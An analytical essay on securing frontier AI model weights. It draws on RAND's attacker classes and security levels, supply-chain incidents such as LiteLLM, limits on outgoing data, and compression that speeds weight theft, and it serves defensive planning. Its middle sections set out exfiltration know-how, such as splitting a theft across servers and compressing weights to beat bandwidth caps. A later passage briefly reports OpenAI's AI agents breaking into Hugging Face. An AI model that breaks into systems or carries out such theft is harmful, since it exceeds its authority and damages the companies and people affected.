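LiteLLM's developers have since split their release process into four parts that run in separate environments: two kinds of tests, the security scans and the publishing of releases. A malicious scanner can now read only what the scan needs, which no longer includes the publishing credentials. Starting with version 1.83.0, the developers also sign their ready-to-run images so users can check where they came from, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack.

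The publishing step still needs its own tools, and malware in one of them would find the credentials as before. A signature shows only that a release came out of the official process, so it exposes an upload made with a stolen credential, but an attacker who gets into the process will obtain a genuine signature for the malware.

For an AI developer, the most dangerous build is the one that produces software for the weight servers. Malicious code added to that build will run next to the weights with the server's permissions, however well the build was isolated. The company can build the software twice, on machines with different administrators, and install it only if the two results match. This catches a tampered build server but not a malicious package that both builds include.

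### Short-lived, narrow credentials

PyPI advises projects to replace their long-lived publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, which gives the build service a new, short-lived token for each release. A thief has to use that token immediately, before it expires. If LiteLLM had already been using Trusted Publishers, the malicious scanner would have found no long-lived token to steal.

Malware that stays on the server can request a new credential from the metadata service whenever the old one expires, just as malware on a laptop can wait for the next session. Narrow permissions help more than expiry does. An inference server's credential can be limited to reading one model's file, and the storage system can reject that credential from any other machine, much as a device-bound session fails on any other laptop.

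A thief can still have the server read the weights and then send them out from there, so the company has to control where its servers can send data. The LiteLLM malware sent the data it stole to a web address registered for the purpose. A server allowed to contact only a few approved addresses would have blocked that connection.

Limiting outgoing data helps too, because a model's answers are tiny next to its weights. An inference server can handle about 1,000 conversations at once by sending 200 kilobytes of text a second. If its outgoing connection is capped at that rate, a thief needs about 58 days to send out 1 terabyte of weights, and customers get no answers in the meantime. But malware in a shared package may run on 100 such servers, and if each sends a different hundredth of the file, the theft takes about 14 hours. To prevent this, all replies can be sent through a gateway that allows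 only normal-length answers to open requests. A thief can then get data out only by hiding it inside answers, which is much slower.

### Keeping office systems apart from weight storage

Business software will keep having flaws, and a company with hundreds of suppliers can't inspect all of it, but it can make sure that no supplier has a connection to the weights. Sales, personnel and chat systems would use one network and one set of accounts, the weight servers would use another, and no token would work in both. Anthropic's statement about the October intrusion is consistent with this kind of separation, though the company has not described how it keeps the two apart. After its own incidents, METR similarly began running its public services on infrastructure separate from its internal systems.

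An intruder in the office systems may still learn from meeting transcripts and Slack messages who maintains the weight servers, which packages run there and when the next copy will move to another data centre. The intruder can use this information to choose an engineer to deceive or a package to alter.

The IT department is the weakest part of the separation, because its systems usually manage everybody's laptops. Anthropic said that Cathedral reached IT systems, but did not say which ones. At many companies, someone who controls the device-management system can install software on any employee's computer, and someone who controls the help-desk system can approve a new security key. If these systems also cover the few engineers who can reach the weights, an intruder can use them to get from a flaw in office software to the weights. Those engineers' restricted computers and keys need to be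 managed separately, by administrators who don't use the office tools for it. This is expensive for a group of thirty people, and it slows routine jobs such as replacing a broken laptop.

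## Why strong login is a baseline and not a defense against capable states

Giving thirty engineers separate computers, keys and administrators is expensive, and whether a developer needs to do it depends on who wants to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes the security that would probably stop each one. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Security keys first appear at the second of the report's five security levels.

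### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines the classes by the resources behind a single operation, so one organisation can appear in several. A skilled group counts as OC2 when the company it attacks is a low priority.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
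| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they already have access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

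The budget rises only tenfold between OC3 and OC4, but a state also has things that a gang can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept traffic on communications networks. According to RAND, the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, and the US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Even the strongest states run only a handful of OC5 operations. An AI developer can therefore face OC4 operations without being any state's top priority.

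A state also pays less per attempt than the price of its tools suggests. If it spends $500,000 on a previously unknown browser flaw and uses it in 50 operations, the flaw costs $10,000 per operation. In the earlier inequality for an attacker's choice of route, p × V > c, V is very large for a state and c is modest, so the state will try routes that a criminal would not consider.

### Where the security key comes in

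At SL1, which should stop amateurs, RAND asks for single sign-on and multi-factor login on all accounts with sensitive access. The second factor is usually a text message or a code from an app, which a phishing page can relay to the genuine site. RAND considers SL1 sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

SL2 requires FIDO security keys for sensitive interactions, including reading the weights directly, changing code that can access them, and changing any configuration that affects the system's security. The key's owner has to use it for every such interaction, or at least whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last use. An engineer who touched her key at nine o'clock would have to touch it again before reading the weights at ten. She also couldn't copy them to her laptop, because SL2 allows weights only on servers. A company that requires the key only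 at the morning login falls short of SL2.

The 60-second rule would make a copied session token nearly useless for reading weights. It does less against malware that stays on the laptop and waits for the user's next touch of the security key. If the storage system checks the key only when a transfer starts, that one touch could release the whole file.

The rest of SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere: prompt software updates, logs that nobody can edit, regular searches for unauthorised copies of the weights (or a system that prevents them), supplier reviews, and tests by outside specialists. These measures should stop most professional opportunists. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes organised crime syndicates and insiders, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Among criminals, strong login is therefore an adequate baseline only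 against individuals, and against groups that are not trying very hard to get into one particular company.

Security keys are at a low level because of how the researchers built the levels. They listed 38 kinds of attack and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. They then put each defense in the lowest level whose attackers had more than about a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. Even amateurs can trick people into revealing passwords, so protection against that starts at the lowest level. Measures at low levels are still important, because each level includes everything below it, and a company at SL5 would also use security keys.

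### What the higher levels add

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multi-factor login; limits on access to weights | Not specified |
| SL2 | OC2 | Security keys; weights only on servers; copies that break the rules prevented or searched for | Not specified |
| SL3 | OC3 | Few people with access; interfaces that don't release the file; insider programme | 2 |
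| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; special hardware at every outside connection | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built sealed hardware; no recovery of lost keys | 8 |

At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker may be an employee or control an employee's computer. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Another 50 could work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that returns very little data. Sensitive code changes need two people's approval, a rule that Safe's storage system apparently did not enforce.

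Everyone else uses an interface that returns only results. Such an interface is hard to design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets someone copy them all by running it repeatedly. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings give researchers the full weights, so a company that moves to SL3 would have to rebuild some of its researchers' everyday software.

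At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Weights are kept in a separate setup, and all its outside connections run through simple devices that can't execute arbitrary code. Changes to the code that handles weights take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100, at least ten of whom have worked for or against capable state attackers.

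Several SL5 measures block attacks that bypass the login. If someone loses a key that protects the weights, nobody can issue a replacement, and the data it protected are gone. An attacker therefore cannot get in by asking the help desk for a new key. Nobody, including authorized staff, may work on the system alone.

RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For models in public use, SL5 also calls for something like a hardware security module that holds all the weights, not just their decryption key, and can run and fine-tune the model but never release it. The researchers knew of no such device. They expected that a developer would also need help from the national security community. RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than SL4: SL4 should "likely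 thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

The independent layers defend more generally against attackers with unknown methods. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state breaks any given layer half the time. It would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent of the time, and eight layers 0.4 percent of the time. As with Bybit's signers, the extra layers add little if the same few people run them all.

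### How the experts scored the routes

The experts scored each kind of attack from 1 to 5 by how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20 percent to 5 for a chance above 80 percent. The table gives RAND's scores for ten of its 38 kinds of attack, beside the closest matching cases from earlier sections. Some of the matches are loose.

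| Kind of attack | Closest case | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, including phishing | Text messages to Cloudflare's staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | The credentials Cloudflare didn't replace | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | Safe's cloud account | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration | OpenAI's forum login | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
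| Secret material that undermines a protocol | Microsoft's signing key | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | The Entra ID flaw of 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | Twitter's employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Impostors hired for remote work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the company uses | Drift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
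| Outside code in the company's software | LiteLLM | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Social engineering is the only attack in the table that scores above 3 for OC2 attackers, so taking away most of its value weakens them considerably. For OC4 attackers, it is one of five attacks that score 5. A state that can't phish an engineer still has four other attacks that the experts gave the same high chance of success, and bribery scores only one point lower.

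The scores don't measure how much security keys reduce these chances. The experts assumed a victim at SL1, an average technology company whose staff probably use codes from text messages or apps. A developer that has issued security keys and locked down its suppliers would have lower scores in several rows. The experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if he needed other attacks to steal them, so a 5 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of theft.

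RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. The scores date from 2024, and RAND says the nature of social engineering attacks could change very quickly.

The low scores for stolen signing keys reflect how easily an attacker can steal one particular company's secret. But a company can also suffer from such a theft as a customer of the identity provider. RAND counts this among attacks through services a company uses, which score 5 for OC4, and lists the 2023 Microsoft intrusion and the 2022 Okta breach as examples. That score reflects how easily an attacker can find some supplier whose failure lets him in.

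Some attacks are feasible only for states. RAND counts eight that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3, though its table seems to show nine. They include reading data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, getting past physical access controls, armed break-ins, and pressuring the company through its investors. Most of these attacks involve no login.

### Closing one route out of five

Invented odds show the effect more plainly than the scores can. Suppose an attacker has five routes to a developer's weights and tries them all, and his success on one is independent of his success on the others. If his chances are p₁ to p₅, he succeeds on at least one route with probability

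P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

| Route | Criminal | Capable state actor |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 30% | 90% |
| Malware on an endpoint | 10% | 60% |
| Identity provider | 2% | 30% |
| Insider | 5% | 40% |
| Supplier | 8% | 50% |
| **At least one of the five** | **46%** | **99%** |
| **At least one, with phishing closed** | **23%** | **92%** |

The criminal has a 46 percent chance of success, since the probability of failing on every route is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.54. If security keys reduce the chance of successful phishing to zero, the criminal's overall chance falls to 23 percent. The state's chance falls by only seven percentage points, because it still has a 60 percent chance of succeeding through malware and a 50 percent chance through a supplier.

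Strong login still greatly improves the developer's chance of keeping its weights from the state, which rises tenfold, from 0.8 percent to 8.4 percent. If the developer also reduces the state's chance of success on each of the other four routes to 5 percent, the state's overall chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. If the developer made the same reductions but left phishing open, the state would still succeed 92 percent of the time. The other defenses therefore give little protection against a state unless strong login is also in place, even though strong login does little by itself.

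The formula's assumptions are wrong, and the errors can raise or lower its estimate. A failed attempt can alert the security team and make later attempts harder, so the formula may overstate the attacker's chances. But one route can also make another easier, as when an intruder reads a company's office chat to learn which engineer to deceive, and a state that loses one route can put more people on the rest. Many criminals don't try all five routes. For someone who only sends phishing messages, security keys lower the chance of success from 30 percent to nearly zero, so the example probably understates their value against ordinary crime.

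RAND makes the same point without numbers: more investment in one category of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

### A limit that applies whichever route the thief used

A thief who gets in still has to copy the file out. A limit on the speed of outgoing data slows the theft equally whether the thief stole a token, bribed an employee or altered a software package. At 1 megabyte per second, copying a 1-terabyte file takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Over the office connection in the earlier example, it would take about 2 hours 13 minutes.

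Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress model weights more than usual because the compressed copy doesn't have to run quickly. Their method divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns, then does the same to the remaining error. The thief later rebuilds the model and repairs it with a little more training. On a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, they compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter and lost only 1.6 percent on a standard knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. In their model of an attack on a large developer, compression shortens the theft from months to days.

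The compression method was not tested on a frontier model. The larger reported figures, up to about 100-fold, rest partly on how closely the compressed weights of bigger models match the originals, which is only indirect evidence that those models would still work well. But in 2024 RAND had already advised developers to assume the useful size of their weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, and tenfold is a sensible planning figure.

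Brown and colleagues estimate the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. The table uses their formula with an invented p of 1 percent.

| Limit on output | Time for 1 terabyte | Time after tenfold compression | Chance that the compressed theft goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 99% |
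| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 116 days | 31% |
| 5% of the file per year (about 1.6 kilobytes per second) | 20 years | 2 years | Under 0.1% |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore gives a security team very little time once the thief compresses the file. The last row is RAND's example for SL4, where the limit covers all connections out of the protected set-up and is enforced by hardware, such as cables of limited capacity. An intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in software, but can't increase the capacity of a cable.

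The result depends heavily on detection. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. If the chance of noticing a state's intrusion is 0.1 percent a day, the two-year theft in the last row has a 48 percent chance of going unnoticed. The stolen model would by then be two years old. It may still be dangerous, but it would be worth much less to a competitor.

Some of the experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible without severe harm to legitimate use. For a research cluster, the supporters seem to be right, since researchers mostly need test scores and short outputs. For a public chatbot, the critics are right unless the limit is much looser or the company checks that everything going out is an ordinary answer. In the earlier example, an inference server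 needed 200 kilobytes per second for 1,000 conversations, or about 200 bytes per second each, so a limit of 1.6 kilobytes per second would allow only eight conversations at a time from the whole protected set-up. RAND acknowledges that setting the right threshold needs more research.

Limits on each person's output also need care, because a thief may control several accounts. One option at SL3 gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A thief who controls all 50 could extract a compressed file of 100 gigabytes in two months. Strong login helps by making it harder to take over many accounts at once.

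A thief can get around any network limit by physically removing a disk, so the higher levels also restrict who and what may enter the room. At SL4, phones, laptops and memory sticks are not allowed near the machines that hold the weights.

Confidential computing is the other control that works whatever route an attacker takes. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only code the company has approved. That code outputs only the model's answers. An administrator with a genuine login can start and stop the machine but can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

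### What developers promise and where they stand

AI companies have written voluntary policies that tie a model's security to how dangerous it could be. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as early examples. The levels in these policies often refer to the attackers a model should withstand, but in 2024 RAND found that they did not yet include concrete security plans. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes commitments to protect against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which correspond to OC3. A developer that keeps such a commitment has reached SL3 but has not committed to withstanding attacks by capable states.

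Outsiders have little evidence about whether companies keep these promises. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier AI companies were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", though she thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. She works with people who know the companies' defences, but she presented this as her own estimate, and it is now more than a year old.

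The estimate may have been generous, because Thiergart said in the talk that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, although she expected companies to end this. By RAND's benchmark, a company that allows this has not fully met SL2, whatever login its staff use.

In response to the incidents of 2026, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI co-founder Brockman, describes the company's broader plans after its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Brockman writes that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with user credentials that had leaked onto the internet, and that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do.

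OpenAI now uses its models to check code before release, to look for ways into its own systems, and to examine almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. It keeps people in charge of the most important decisions. It also says it is designing systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. That is the same principle as RAND's independent layers, but in his post Brockman doesn't say how many layers there are, what they protect, or which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. He makes no promise about model weights.

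Brockman also gives a reason to doubt that the old attacker classes will remain accurate. He asked one of OpenAI's public models to examine his simple personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. He adds that models anyone can download are only a few months behind in hacking ability. RAND defines OC2 as one capable person with $10,000 and a few weeks. If AI agents let that person do the work of a larger team, an attack that once needed a syndicate may become possible for an individual, and SL2 will stop fewer people than it did in 2024. Hacktron's three researchers got a working exploit from a model within hours, but they were already specialists.

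Brockman expects that AI may eventually favour defenders, because it can find and repair flaws faster than security teams could. OpenAI sells such tools, so he has an interest in this view. The argument is reasonable for software but applies much less to employees with valid access. Even a company with flawless code can employ someone who copies its documents into a personal account, as Ding did at Google.

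### Is SL3 enough, or is nothing enough?

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed mostly over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, including states. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

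The incidents in earlier sections partly support the first group. The intruder that Cloudflare believed was a state used credentials the company should have replaced, and could get no further after eight days. Microsoft's intruders had a key that should have expired two years earlier. Safe's attackers, who worked for North Korea according to the FBI, persuaded a developer to run a malicious project. These attackers did not need to read emissions from a machine or break into a building, and several of the weaknesses they used would count as failures at SL2 or SL3. A company that met SL3 everywhere would have closed most of these routes.

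But these are the operations that somebody noticed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If that is right, the public record overrepresents careless attackers and simple methods, and a developer that plans only for what it has read about will underestimate the best attackers. A state also has no reason to use its most valuable methods on a company that still leaves old credentials in place, but it may start using them once the simple routes are closed.

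The second group can point to cases in which very strong defences failed. RAND cites breaches in which American intelligence agencies lost their own hacking tools, and the attack on Iran's nuclear programme. According to press accounts of the Iran attack, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and also attacked five suppliers. Neither an isolated network nor a perfect login system could have stopped a mechanic whom the plant had admitted.

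These cases show that an OC5 operation can succeed against a strong defence, but the experts' claim that no defence is even a significant hurdle is much harder to support. The Iranian operation needed front companies, five suppliers and a person willing to carry the device. If states can run only a handful of operations at that level, a defence that forces them to use one is valuable even if the operation succeeds. Thiergart takes a similar position. She calls SL5 really hard and thinks the industry is about three years late, but believes developers can still make an attack much more expensive.

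Practical limits may decide whether a developer adopts SL5. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could answer users' requests at all at that level. She adds that American security clearances are too slow for the industry, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre. A developer can apply different levels to different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but a much lower level for its research ideas. A developer could also keep its most capable unreleased model in a small isolated set-up with few staff and no outside users, and run its public models under SL3.

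The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that good interfaces can ease the conflict, because a researcher who can get results without being able to copy the weights adds much less risk than one who can read the weight file.

These estimates all assume a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. RAND warns that protection is considerably harder for a developer whose own government has a history of using state power for such operations at home. The government could openly demand the weights, and the company's staff would log in with their own security keys to hand them over.
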